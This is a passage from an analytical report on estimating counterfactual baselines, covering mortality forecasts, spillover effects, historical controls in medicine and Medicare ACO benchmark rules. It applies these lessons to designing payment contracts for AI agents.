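Most effects of AI on income or health are likely to be closer in size to Germany's excess deaths than to Peru's. If an agent raises its users' income by 5% and the baseline forecast is 4% too low, the measured gain is 9%, and a developer paid in proportion to that gain receives 80% too much. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, already uses forecasts to set some payments.

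### A flat average or a trend

Even with correct data, researchers must decide whether past trends would have continued. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19?* compared deaths in 2020 with two baselines, after allowing for changes in population. The first used average death rates from 2016 to 2019, and the second extended the trend in those rates into 2020.

| Country | Deaths in 2020 compared with the average | Deaths in 2020 compared with the trend |
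|---|---|---|
| Germany | −2.4% | +0.9% |
| Sweden | +3.0% | +8.3% |
| Spain | +14.8% | almost the same |

In Germany, deaths fell or rose depending on the choice of baseline. The 95% confidence intervals extended only about 0.2 percentage points either side of each estimate, so a reader who looked only at the statistical error would have been confident in whichever result the researchers published.

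The gap between a baseline that averages past years and one that extends their trend widens with time. In *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?*, Kucharski points out that Sweden's mortality in 2018 and especially 2019 was well below that of 2017. An average of the three years therefore gives a high baseline and makes Sweden's excess mortality after 2020 substantially negative. If a death rate falls from 100 to 97 to 94 over three years, the average is 97, while a straight line predicts 91 for the next year and 79 four years later. The gap between the two baselines grows from 6 points to 18.

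Researchers can test a method by forecasting a year they already have data for, such as 2019 from the data for 2015 to 2018. They can also simulate data with a known baseline, as Ferenci (2023) did in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* to investigate the German error. Both tests help them choose a method, but neither shows whether the years after a treatment would have resembled the years before it had there been no treatment.

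### What a forecast can measure when everyone is affected

Celli and colleagues worked out which effects researchers can estimate from a control group and which from a forecast. The answer depends on whether the researchers know each person's exposure, meaning how strongly other people's treatment affects that person. The table restates the results in this report's terms.

| Who is exposed to spillovers | Is exposure known? | From a control group | From a forecast |
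|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | not applicable | effect of treatment | effect of treatment |
| Some people | yes | individual, spillover and total effects | spillover and total effects |
| Some people | no | none | average total effect on the treated, average effect on the population |
| Everyone | yes | individual effect at a given exposure | spillover and total effects |
| Everyone | no | none | average spillover and total effects, average effect on the population |

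When spillovers reach everyone, a control group can show at most the individual effect, and only if treated and untreated people have the same exposure to the spillovers. Random assignment makes the two groups' exposure similar on average, even if nobody can measure that exposure.

A forecast can recover Y(0,0) because everyone's outcomes before the treatment came from a world without it. Celli and colleagues need three assumptions. The first is no anticipation, meaning that earlier outcomes do not already reflect the coming treatment. The second is that the untreated process is stable, so the past would have remained a good guide to the future if the treatment had never arrived. The third is that outcomes are predictable enough to forecast with only a small error. Deaths in 2019 easily meet the first assumption, since anticipation of the pandemic did not affect them. The other two are harder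 to check.

Celli and colleagues also simulated a policy in the 3,109 counties of the contiguous United States and Washington, D.C. The policy applied to 200 randomly chosen counties, and its spillovers reached every county but weakened with distance. They forecast one period ahead from five earlier periods, using either a machine-learning model or a straight line for each county. The table gives results over 200 simulations, with the standard deviation of the estimates in brackets.

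| Effect | True value | Average error, machine learning | Average error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect on treated counties | 5.93 | 0.09 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.66) |
| Spillover on untreated counties | 0.94 | 0.02 (0.56) | 0.06 (0.63) |
| Average effect on all counties | 1.26 | 0.03 (0.56) | 0.06 (0.63) |

The control-group method could not produce an estimate, because every county was affected. The forecasts were almost right on average, but a single forecast could be far off. For the spillover, 95% of the machine-learning estimates would lie between about −0.1 and 2, so one study was often not enough to tell a real spillover from none.

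Having thousands of counties did little to reduce this error, because each period brought a shock that moved all counties together. Subtracting a control group's results cancels such a shock, but the forecasting method includes it in the estimated effect of the treatment. In a version of the simulation where some counties were unaffected and the researchers knew which ones, the control-group estimate of the spillover had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.55 for the machine-learning forecast. The simulation was also designed to satisfy the stability assumption, which may not hold in a real economy.

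In Celli and colleagues' study of police guards in Buenos Aires, the result depended on the baseline. When they used blocks more than two blocks away as controls, they found no clear effect on thefts across the three neighbourhoods. When they used a forecast instead, they found that thefts had risen overall, by 0.029 per block in August 1994. They interpret this as evidence that guards drove thieves to more distant blocks.

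That explanation is doubtful. Compared with the forecast, August had about 7 fewer thefts in guarded blocks and their immediate neighbours but 33 more in the blocks farther away, which is more than thieves moving elsewhere would account for. Guarding some blocks may have taken police away from others, as Celli and colleagues acknowledge. But car theft may also have risen across the city that month for unrelated reasons. The data began only in April, so the forecast could not adjust for any usual rise in August.

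### More periods before the treatment

Huber (2026), in *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods*, extends this result. With two earlier periods and a straight-line trend, the forecast adds the latest change to the latest outcome:

Forecast = Y₀ + (Y₀ − Y₋₁) = 2Y₀ − Y₋₁

Y₀ is the average outcome in the last period before treatment, and Y₋₁ is the average in the period before that. If average income rose from 96 to 100 between those periods, the forecast is 104, and an observed average of 107 implies a total effect of 3. With data from more periods before treatment, the forecast can follow a more complicated trend. Huber's method also lets trends differ between people with different characteristics, and it can use surveys that interview different people each time.

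Huber shows that to split the total effect on treated people into its individual and spillover parts, researchers must assume that treated and untreated people with the same exposure and characteristics would experience the same average spillover. They must also observe both groups at each level of exposure. A randomised holdout would help with both requirements.

Huber also proposes checking the forecast against people whom researchers classify as unexposed, since their outcomes should match it. In Buenos Aires, the original study treated blocks more than two blocks away as unaffected, but theft there was clearly higher than forecast. Either the forecast was wrong or the guards had affected those blocks after all, and the check can't show which. Researchers also can't use the check if they accept that AI has affected everyone.

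Huber applied the method to the compulsory licensing of enemy-owned patents in the United States in 1919. Licensing increased later patenting in both the licensed fields and closely related ones, so comparing the two understates the total effect. A holdout understates the benefit of an agent in the same way when the agent also reduces fraud against non-users.

### How forecast errors grow

Deaths are easier to forecast than many economic outcomes because an unusual year often has little effect on later years. A bad influenza season raises deaths for one winter, and the next year may begin close to the old trend. Incomes and prices tend to drift because they continue from their new level after a shock.

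Suppose that an outcome changes each year by a known trend plus a random amount with a standard deviation of s. If the random changes are independent, their variances add up. After h years, the forecast error has a standard deviation of:

s × √h

The error after four years is therefore twice the error after one. In practice, researchers must also estimate the trend. If they average n earlier yearly changes, any error in that average repeats every year, and the standard deviation becomes:

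s × √(h + h²/n)

The table uses s = 2%.

| Years ahead | Error if the trend is known | Error if researchers estimate it from five yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 11.0% |

When the trend is estimated, the 95% range after four years is about 10.5% either side of the forecast. A 5% rise in everyone's income caused by an AI agent would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary drift. Surveying more people would not help if the random changes came from recessions or interest rates that affected them all.

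### Historical controls in medicine

The simplest forecast assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same. In medicine, researchers who make this assumption compare patients on a new treatment with earlier patients who did not receive it, called historical controls. *Randomized Versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined six treatments that researchers had tested both with historical controls and in randomised trials. The new treatment did better in 44 of 56 studies with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%).

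Treated patients had similar outcomes in both kinds of study. The difference arose because historical controls did worse than randomised controls, and adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics changed little. Some of the randomised trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit, so the 20% is not a perfect standard. But small trials cannot explain why the historical controls did worse.

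Later comparisons suggest that non-randomised studies are often informative but tend to be too favourable. In *Comparison of Evidence of Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, Ioannidis, Haidich and colleagues (2001) compared the two kinds of study on 45 medical topics. The results were strongly correlated (0.75), but the non-randomised studies found larger effects in 28 topics and smaller ones in 11. Many of the non-randomised studies had controls from the same period, so this result does not isolate the problem with historical controls.

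*The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (Pocock, 1976) lists the conditions under which historical controls are acceptable. They should come from a recent study by the same organisation, with the same standard treatment, entry rules and way of measuring outcomes. The patients in the two studies should have similar characteristics, and there should be no other reason to expect different results. International guidance for drug regulators, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), limits the use of controls from outside the trial mainly to diseases with a highly predictable course and treatments with a dramatic effect.

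Whether an effect counts as dramatic depends on how large the bias might be. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) suggest in *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* that a tenfold difference in outcomes is very unlikely to be due to bias alone. Some uses of AI may pass this test. If people with no training in programming can build a working app in an afternoon, a researcher hardly needs a control group to know that they could not have done so in 2021. But a 5% rise in their income could be due to bias alone.

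### Using data from before ChatGPT

The last data collected before ChatGPT's release are from 2022, so a forecast for late 2026 has to extend four years ahead, and one for late 2032 has to extend ten. Few people expected ChatGPT, so the no-anticipation assumption is fairly safe for that starting date. It is less safe for later AI agents, because students and employers have had time to plan for them. Even 2022 was not quite free of AI assistance, since some job seekers already had AI help with their writing and some programmers had automatic code completion.

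A greater difficulty is that the years before ChatGPT include the pandemic. Suppose that the average income in some occupation, in constant prices, was as follows:

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 102 | 104 | 96 | 104 | 112 |

A straight line through 2017–2019 predicts an income of 118 in 2026. A line through all six years from 2017 to 2022 predicts 114, and a line through the recovery from 2020 to 2022 predicts 144. If the actual income in 2026 is 120, AI appears to have raised income by 2, raised it by 6 or lowered it by 24, depending on the forecast. Leaving out the pandemic years seems sensible, but the forecast must then extend seven years ahead, and it would miss changes that began in the pandemic, such as remote work, and might have lasted even without AI.

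The pandemic's effect on deaths was easier to detect than the effects of AI are likely to be. Deaths rose within weeks and in waves, which made an unrelated cause less plausible. AI adoption has taken years, so any gradual change since 2022 could be mistaken for its effect. Economists already disagree about whether AI or interest rates explain the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, and comparing employment with a forecast would count the effects of both as effects of AI.

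Old data also cover different tasks. A forecast of how long a programmer would take to fix a bug in 2026 is little help in measuring what AI does for a programmer who now spends the day supervising agents on work that nobody would have attempted in 2022. Income, hours of work and health avoid some of this problem because they can be measured both before and after the arrival of AI. Researchers would still have to forecast how work would have changed without AI.

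A forecast can still be useful alongside a holdout. In the imaginary job market at 90% adoption, a holdout shows an individual effect of 17.2 percentage points. Suppose a forecast puts the total effect on users at 1.7 points, with a standard error of 4. Subtracting the individual effect from the total effect gives a spillover of −15.5 points. Both the total effect and the spillover have a 95% margin of about 8 points, so non-users have clearly lost out, but users could be better or worse off than if nobody had AI.

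### Where structural models help

Economists can also try to calculate what society would be like without AI. A structural model describes how people and firms make decisions and how those decisions affect prices, wages and hiring. Researchers estimate the model from existing data, then remove AI from it and calculate the new outcome. Galdin and Silbert's simulated freelance market is an example, though it started from a market without AI.

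Such models are most useful for effects that reach everyone through a market, because they can represent a world that no longer exists. They can also keep other conditions as they are in 2026, so a recession need not be counted as an effect of AI. But Celli and colleagues explain that researchers must make assumptions about behaviour and the mathematical form of each relationship. When data cannot test those assumptions, the estimated spillovers may depend heavily on them.

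In a simple job-market example, 90% of applicants use AI. Researchers observe that 51.7% of users and 34.5% of non-users find work, or 50% of all applicants. To calculate Y(0,0), they must assume something about how AI has changed the number of jobs. The table gives effects in percentage points.

| Assumed effect of AI on jobs | Chance of work without AI, Y(0,0) | Total effect on users | Spillover on non-users |
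|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more jobs | 45.5% | +6.3 | −11.0 |
| No change | 50.0% | +1.7 | −15.5 |
| 10% fewer jobs | 55.6% | −3.8 | −21.1 |

All three rows fit the observed data equally well. Choosing between them requires evidence on how firms respond when hiring becomes cheaper or software can do more of the work.

Researchers can also test a model on results they did not use to build it. The French job-search experiment allowed such a test because some areas had no programme. For a model of the whole economy without AI, researchers would have to use less direct tests, such as whether it correctly predicts what happens when AI use rises from 60% to 95% in some towns.

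## Medicare's savings payments: a benchmark that absorbs the savings it should measure

The US Medicare programme already pays organisations for doing better than an estimated baseline. Since 2012, doctors and hospitals have been able to form accountable care organizations (ACOs), which are responsible for the cost and quality of care for a group of patients. Medicare still pays for each visit, test and operation. After each year, it compares the total with a spending target called the benchmark. If the total is lower, the ACO can receive part of the difference.

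Many ACOs must also repay part of any overspending. New ones can delay this, though TechTarget reports that the maximum delay falls from seven years to five for agreements starting in 2027 or later.

The largest scheme, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, has 511 ACOs and 12.6 million patients (Legal 500, *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program*, 2026). In 2025 it saved a record $7.4 billion, of which Medicare kept $2.5 billion (LaPointe, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*, 2026). Nobody knows what the same patients would have cost without ACOs, so the accuracy of the $7.4 billion figure depends on the benchmarks used to estimate that cost.

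### How Medicare builds the benchmark

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates an ACO's payment in five main steps:

1. **Patients.** CMS assigns each patient to the ACO whose doctors provide the largest part of the patient's primary care.
2. **Past spending.** It averages Medicare's spending on the ACO's patients over the three years before the agreement, adjusting for their health. In a first agreement the three years have weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, and in later ones they count equally.
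3. **Regional adjustment.** If the ACO's patients cost less than similar patients nearby, CMS raises the benchmark by up to half of the difference. An ACO can get credit for earlier savings instead, if that is worth more.
4. **Trend.** Each year, CMS raises the benchmark in line with the growth of Medicare spending in the region and the country. An ACO with 10% of the region's patients gets a weight of 10% on national growth and 90% on regional growth.
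5. **Payment.** If spending is far enough below the benchmark, the ACO keeps a share of the difference, up to 75%.

Suppose an ACO's patients used to cost $12,000 a year each, while similar patients in the region cost $13,000. With a regional weight of 35%, the benchmark starts at 12,000 + 0.35 × 1,000 = $12,350. After 4% growth it is $12,844. If the ACO then spends $12,400 per patient, its measured saving is $444, and it receives 75% of that, or $333.

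But if the ACO had changed nothing, its costs would have grown by 4% to $12,480. It has therefore saved $80, and Medicare has paid it $333. Cappello, an economist at Boston College, concludes that the regional adjustment lets some ACOs earn payments without reducing spending. But the adjustment also gives efficient groups a reason to join, since a benchmark based only on their own low spending would leave them little to gain.

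### When most of a region belongs to ACOs

The trend in step 4 causes a different problem, which gets worse as the programme grows. Suppose 80% of a region's patients are in ACOs and each ACO cuts spending by 2% during its agreement. Average spending in the region falls by 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%, and benchmarks tied to the regional trend fall with it. Each ACO therefore appears to have saved only 0.4%.

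| Share of patients in ACOs | Fall in regional spending | Measured saving of each ACO | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Like the control group in the prostate screening trial, the regional average includes people who get the treatment. When 80% of patients are in ACOs, an ACO with a 75% share earns $36 for each patient who would have cost $12,000, instead of $180. Another ACO in the same region that saved nothing would be 1.6% over its benchmark and might owe Medicare money, even though it had not made anyone's care more expensive.

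CMS could leave the ACO's own patients out of the regional average, but this barely helps if other ACOs are saving too. If one ACO has 10% of the patients and its rivals have 70%, then 78% of the remaining patients are still in ACOs, and the measured saving rises only from 0.40% to 0.44%. Leaving out all ACO patients would restore the full 2% if the other patients were comparable and unaffected. They may not be, because a doctor who orders fewer unnecessary scans for ACO patients will probably order fewer for everyone.

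National growth is a better comparison while ACOs are common in only some regions. As ACOs spread, they slow national growth too. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2018) put the share of traditional Medicare patients in ACOs at about one-third. At that share, an ACO that saves 2% would appear to save about 1.3%.

### Resetting the benchmark

A successful ACO can also lower its own future benchmark, even in a region with no other ACOs. Suppose each patient would cost Medicare $12,000 a year without the ACO, ignoring inflation, and the ACO cuts this to $11,400. During its first agreement, its measured saving is $600 per patient each year. When the agreement ends, usually after five years, CMS calculates a new benchmark from recent spending, which is now $11,400. If the ACO keeps costs there, its measured saving is zero, although Medicare still spends $600 less per patient each year than it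 would without the ACO.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cappello finds that it encourages ACOs to delay savings to avoid lowering their next benchmark. ACOs can also gain from spending more. When the last year before a first agreement has a 60% weight, an extra $100 per patient in that year raises the benchmark by $60 in each of the next five years. An ACO that keeps 60% of its savings could collect an extra $180 per patient over those five years, on top of Medicare's payment for the extra care.

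When CMS resets an ACO's benchmark, it gives the ACO credit for half of its earlier savings, and from 2027 it will raise this to 75%. In the example, 75% credit sets the new benchmark at $11,850, so the ACO has a measured saving of $450 a year instead of zero. But the credit applies only to measured savings. In the region where 80% of patients are in ACOs, the ACO that truly saved 2% has a measured saving of 0.4%, so its credit is 0.3%.

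### A trend projected in advance

In 2024, CMS introduced the Accountable Care Prospective Trend (ACPT), which ACOs cannot lower by saving money during their agreement. According to eCFR's *Accountable Care Prospective Trend (ACPT)*, it is a projection of growth in national Medicare spending that CMS fixes when an agreement begins and converts into a flat dollar amount. It makes up one-third of the yearly benchmark update, and observed regional and national growth make up the rest. CMS (2026) says the ACPT is meant to partly protect ACOs' benchmarks from both their individual and their collective success.

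In the 80% example, two-thirds of the update still falls by 1.6%. This lowers the benchmark by about 1.1%, so the measured saving is 0.9% instead of 0.4%. Giving the projection a weight of 100% would restore the full 2%, if the projection were right.

The ACPT is a forecast-based counterfactual, so it has the same weaknesses as the forecasts of pandemic deaths. It makes benchmarks more predictable for ACOs, which otherwise learn how much their benchmark grew only long after the year has ended. Milliman's *Predictability vs. accuracy in MSSP benchmarks* (2025) points out that this predictability also exposes ACOs to the risk that the projection will be wrong.

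In its first year it was wrong by a lot. Medicare spending grew much faster in 2024 than CMS had projected, which lowered benchmarks for most ACOs that began agreements that year. CMS called the gap "an unusually large discrepancy" and halved the ACPT's weight for 2024 to one-sixth, according to Milliman (2025). The consultants also projected how 140 ACOs that started in 2024 would fare under different weights:

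| Result for 2024 | ACPT weight of one-third | ACPT weight of one-sixth | No ACPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns a share of savings | 114 | 119 | 123 |
| Neither earns nor owes | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Owes a share of losses | 13 | 13 | 13 |

At its full weight, the ACPT would have cost nine ACOs their entire savings payment and reduced the payments of others. The smaller weight gave five of the nine some payment back. The number of ACOs with losses is the same in every column because of an existing safeguard. If an ACO's losses pass a threshold, CMS recalculates its benchmark without the ACPT (Wakely, 2024). This protects an ACO from owing money because of a bad projection, but not from losing its savings payment.

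NAACOS (2024), an association of ACOs, says CMS's own analysis projected that the ACPT would harm nearly a third of them. It objects that a national projection ignores regional differences in cost growth. If costs in an ACO's region rise quickly for reasons beyond its control, its benchmark will be too low, while an ACO in a region with slow growth can be paid without doing anything to reduce costs.

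The gap persisted in 2025. A draft letter from health-care organisations, published by UnityPoint Health (2025), asked CMS to cut the ACPT's weight to zero for agreements starting in 2024 and 2025. NAACOS's *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026) estimated that the ACPT could cost participants over $700 million in payments for 2025. The association has an interest in a high estimate, and Medicare would have kept the money that ACOs lost this way.

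### Guardrails around the projection

In November 2026, CMS kept the ACPT at one-third but limited it, for agreements starting in 2027 or later, to between 1 percentage point below and 1.5 points above observed national growth. CMS will also calculate the projected growth rates separately for each year instead of for the agreement as a whole.

The effect on the benchmark is modest. Wakely's *The CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Reshape MSSP Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the projection is 2 points below actual growth. The new limit halves the gap to 1 point, which raises the overall update by about 0.33 points because the ACPT has a one-third weight. For a patient who costs $12,000, that adds $40.

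CMS applied the lower limit retroactively to ACOs that had started in 2024, 2025 or 2026, beginning with their results for 2025, according to National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026). It delayed the 2025 settlement until November to do this. Raising a benchmark after the year has ended increases the calculated saving without changing spending, so some of the record $7.4 billion may be due to the new rule. Wellvana, a health-care company, reports that CMS is also reopening settlements for 2024 to correct an error in the ACPT.

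The guardrails create a problem because CMS can't tell a bad projection from a real saving. Suppose the projection is exactly right about growth without ACOs, and 80% of patients nationwide are in ACOs that cut spending by 5% in one year. National growth is then 4 points lower than projected. Under the upper limit, CMS treats this gap as a forecasting error and takes 2.5 points off the ACPT. Each ACO's measured saving falls from 2.3% to 1.5%, although it actually saved 5%. The guardrail therefore weakens the ACPT most when ACOs together save the most, which is when they need it.

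### Benchmarks set entirely by administrators

Some researchers would go further and cut the link between benchmarks and observed spending. *The Merits of Administrative Benchmarks for Population-Based Payment Programs* (2022) argues that tying benchmarks to an outside index may avoid the ratchet. In a proposal described by RTI, a research institute, an ACO's past spending would eventually have no effect on its benchmark. Officials would set a growth rate for each region, and benchmarks within a region would differ only with patients' health. An ACO could then keep earning from a lasting saving and would have no reason to delay one.

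The main weakness is that an error in the growth rate accumulates. If officials set growth at 4% a year and an ACO's costs grow at 3%, its spending is 9% below its benchmark after ten years. The gap could come from excellent care, but if costs would have grown by 3% anyway, Medicare is paying for a saving that never happened. The proposal would let officials revise growth rates if the gap between benchmarks and spending became too wide. That limits the cost to Medicare but brings back part of the ratchet, since large savings would also produce a wide gap.

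Benchmark errors are especially expensive in a voluntary programme. Suppose two ACOs would each cost Medicare $100 million and have changed nothing. One has a benchmark 3% too high and the other 3% too low, so the average error is zero. Medicare pays the first ACO $2.25 million at a 75% share, while the second leaves the programme to avoid owing money. CMS similarly worries that its regional adjustment can attract ACOs because their region is expensive, not because they can save money. It cut the adjustment's maximum weight from 50% to 35% for low-spending ACOs in the track with the highest rewards, starting with their second agreement. Accountable for Health, an advocacy group, fears this will weaken incentives for successful ACOs (Payerchin, 2026, *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*).

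Moving to a common standard also discourages groups with high costs, which may have the most to save. In *Benchmark Regionalization in MSSP Disincentivized Higher-Spending ACOs*, Bailey describes a study that found more of these groups left the program after CMS added regional spending to benchmarks. Researchers at Harvard Medical School (2018) had accepted the principle of one standard for each market, but warned CMS that moving to it too quickly would reduce participation and raise Medicare spending.

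CMS will try a gradual version in its LEAD model, which starts in 2027, lasts ten years and does not reset benchmarks in the usual way. According to CMS's *LEAD Model Overview*, ACOs begin with benchmarks based on their own history and are meant to move to standard rates in the second five years. ACOs with high costs get an extra payment of 1.5% of the benchmark, which Wakely says they will not have to repay. LEAD also gives the ACPT a weight of one-third, but Wakely's *Reading Between the LEAD Lines* (2026) reports that CMS proposed in July 2026 to recalculate the ACPT every year. This should keep the projection accurate, but it could also let ACOs' savings lower the benchmark, because each new projection would start from spending they had already reduced.

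### Medicare Advantage and the people left behind

Medicare Advantage pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, and more than half of eligible people have now joined it. CMS sets each county's benchmark, before any quality bonus, at between 95% and 115% of what it expects to spend per person in traditional Medicare there. The people who remain in traditional Medicare are therefore the comparison group for those who have joined a private plan.

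That comparison becomes less accurate if the two groups differ in ways that CMS doesn't record. Suppose that, among people with the same recorded illnesses, half would cost $10,000 a year in traditional Medicare and half would cost $14,000. If everyone stayed, the average would be $12,000. Now suppose three-quarters of the lower-cost half and one-quarter of the higher-cost half join private plans. The average in traditional Medicare rises to $13,000, while the people who left would have cost an average of $11,000 there. A benchmark equal to average spending in traditional Medicare is therefore $2,000 too high per person who joined a private plan, on average. CMS pays more for members with more recorded illnesses, but that adjustment can't correct this error because both halves have the same recorded illnesses.

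Spillovers could have the opposite effect. If insurers persuade doctors to order fewer tests, and the doctors treat all their patients alike, traditional Medicare spending falls and so does the benchmark. ACOs also lower the benchmark by cutting traditional Medicare spending.

A small comparison group also makes the estimate noisier. If yearly spending per person has a standard deviation of $30,000, the average for a county has a standard error of $300 with 10,000 people and about $950 with 1,000. Averaging over several years reduces the noise but makes the benchmark slower to reflect local changes.

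If everyone in a county joined a private plan, CMS would have no current traditional Medicare spending there to measure. It could project old spending forward or borrow figures from elsewhere. It could also use insurers' competing bids, another approach that *The Merits of Administrative Benchmarks* considers. Bids show what insurers would charge, but not what traditional Medicare would have cost. Similarly, a trial comparing two AI agents doesn't show how people would do without either.

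### What would carry over to AI agents

A contract for an AI agent could repeat the mistake in the regional trend by comparing users with a population that also has agents. Suppose an agent adds $200 a month to each user's income, and 80% of people have an equally good one. The average person then gains $160, so a contract that compares users with the average person would measure a gain of only $40. A holdout group without agents would avoid this. Resetting the baseline could also cause the same problem as it does for ACOs. If each renewal used a user's latest income as the new baseline, the developer would earn nothing more for a gain that lasted.

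Medicare has much better data for this than an AI developer is likely to have. It has a bill for almost every service to every patient in traditional Medicare, inside and outside ACOs, going back years before any agreement, and it can audit those bills. There is no comparable record of people's welfare. Tax records could supply income, but measuring life satisfaction requires surveys, and few people will have answered the right ones before they started using AI.

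Medicare also pays for all these patients, so it can set one rule for every ACO and change it when a projection fails, even after the year has ended. Employers and insurers with separate contracts with AI developers would need the developers' consent to do the same. CMS also assigns each patient to only one ACO, so it doesn't pay twice for the same saving. When agents from three companies help someone find a job, nobody assigns that person to one company, and each could claim credit for the whole salary.

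Even with these advantages, Medicare's savings calculation measures spending, which is narrower than welfare. An ACO can spend less by preventing illness or by withholding needed care, and the bills alone may not show which. CMS therefore scores ACOs separately on quality, including blood pressure control, cancer screening and unplanned returns to hospital, and an ACO must meet a quality standard to receive its full share of savings.

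## Paying an AI agent when its baseline is moving

Medicare pays an ACO a share of the gap between a benchmark and what its patients cost. A contract for an AI agent would reward higher welfare instead of lower costs, so the subtraction runs the other way:

payment = s × (Y − B)

The developer receives a share, s, of the user's improvement, Y − B, where Y is the user's outcome with the agent and B is the estimated baseline. If a user earns $4,200 a month with the agent, the baseline is $4,000 and the share is 10%, the developer receives $20 a month. If the developer trains its agent to increase these payments, the agent has the same incentives as the developer.

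### Which payment rules favour the right users

*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) compares rules for paying a provider who chooses whom to treat, with hospitals as the main example. It cites Dranove and colleagues' finding that severely ill patients fared much worse after New York published hospitals' death rates. Hospitals could improve their rates by treating healthier people.

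In the model, the provider knows how well each person would do with and without treatment, and makes whatever choice brings the highest expected payment. The researchers judge a rule by its regret, which is the welfare gain the provider could have achieved minus the gain it did achieve. Suppose an AI developer can choose among three people:

| Person | Welfare without the agent | Welfare with it | Effect |
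|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Ben | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Carl | 95 | 90 | −5 |

The most profitable choice depends on what the contract rewards:

| Payment rewards | Developer serves | Total effect | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' average outcome | Carl | −5 | 40 |
| Users' average improvement | Ben | +30 | 5 |
| Users' total improvement | Ana and Ben | +35 | 0 |

Carl does better with the agent than the others do, although he would do even better without it. Under the second rule, the developer leaves Ana out because she would lower the average.

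Wang and colleagues prove that regret has no upper limit under the first rule. It is at most the largest gain the provider could have achieved under the second, and zero under the third. The last two results require an estimate of the untreated outcome that is right on average for each kind of person. They also prove that any rule that doesn't use untreated outcomes can have unlimited regret, so a payer can't avoid the need for a baseline by rewarding outcomes in a different way.

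The proofs assume no spillovers, so they don't establish whether to use the individual or the society-wide baseline. They also leave out the provider's costs. A developer that spends $30 on each user and keeps 10% of the improvement would turn away anyone who gains less than $300.

### When the estimate is wrong

Let Y₀ be a user's true outcome without the agent, and let E be the agent's effect, so that Y = Y₀ + E. If the estimated baseline is too low by b, then B = Y₀ − b, and:

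payment = s × (Y₀ + E − Y₀ + b) = s × (E + b)

The developer is paid whenever E, the agent's true effect on a user, is greater than −b, where b is the amount by which the baseline is too low. The developer can therefore profit from an agent that harms its users by less than b. If the baseline is $100 a month too low, an agent that costs a user $60 a month appears to bring a gain of $40, and the developer receives 10% of that, or $4. If the baseline is $100 too high, a user who gains $60 appears to lose $40, and the developer has a reason to turn her away.

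A constant error of this kind affects whom the developer serves, but not how the agent should treat the people it already serves, because each extra dollar of their income adds s dollars to the payment, whatever the size of b. If everyone has an agent and developers can't turn people away, the error makes the payment too high or too low but doesn't reward harm. The problem returns if the contract pays for each task separately, because the agent then decides each time whether to act. It also returns if the agent can change the baseline.

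Wang and colleagues prove that the average welfare loss per person is at most twice the average size of the error in the baseline. The error is measured for each person, so it can be large even when the baseline is right on average. Suppose that, among people who look identical to the payer, half would earn $3,000 a month without an agent and half would earn $5,000. The payer sets everyone's baseline at $4,000. The agent raises the first group's income by $500 and lowers the second group's by $500. Compared with the baseline, the first group's $3,500 looks like a loss and the second group's $4,500 looks like a gain. A developer that can tell the groups apart will serve only the people its agent harms. An agent that reads its users' email and bank statements could easily have more information about them than the payer has.

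The researchers simulated this problem with two sets of medical records. They estimated how each patient would do with and without treatment, then worked out which patients a provider would treat if it earned a share of the total improvement. The first set covered horses with colic. A provider would operate on 24% of the horses if the payer knew everything the provider knew. If the payer used the same baseline for every horse, the provider would operate on 62% and achieve about two-thirds of the possible benefit.

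The second set came from a trial of stroke drugs. With a single baseline for everyone, the provider's choices did more harm than good, and adjusting the baseline for age and sex increased the harm, so a payer can't assume a partial adjustment is better than none. Both results are calculations from estimated outcomes, not observations of how providers behaved.

A payer might also estimate the baseline from people the developer chose not to serve. The developer could then lower the baseline by turning away people with poor prospects. A holdout prevents this because the people who go without the agent are chosen at random.

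### Four possible baselines

The table compares a holdout with three alternatives. The last column assumes that a recession hits users and the comparison group equally.

| Baseline | What the contract pays for | How the developer could change the baseline | Effect of a recession on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout observed at the same time | Individual effect, Y(1,p) − Y(0,p) | Make non-users worse off | None |
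| Forecast from older data, fixed in advance | Total effect, plus every other change since then | Influence the data before the forecast or at the next reset | Payment falls |
| Reference agent, such as an older version | Advantage of the new agent over the old one | Neglect or obstruct the old one | None |
| Towns or markets without the service | Total effect on a whole market | Take jobs or customers from those places | None |

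The choice of baseline also determines who bears the risk of a recession. Suppose a forecast puts welfare without AI at 100, the agent adds 5 points, and a recession takes away 8. Users score 97 and the holdout scores 92. A contract based on the holdout pays for 5 points, even though users are worse off than before. A contract based on the forecast shows a loss of 3, so the developer earns nothing even though the agent helped. If a boom adds 8 points instead, the forecast contract pays for 13.

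The payer could adjust the forecast to account for the unemployment rate, which would relieve the developer of most of this risk. But if agents themselves change the unemployment rate, the adjustment will remove part of their effect, just as Medicare's regional trend removes part of ACOs' savings.

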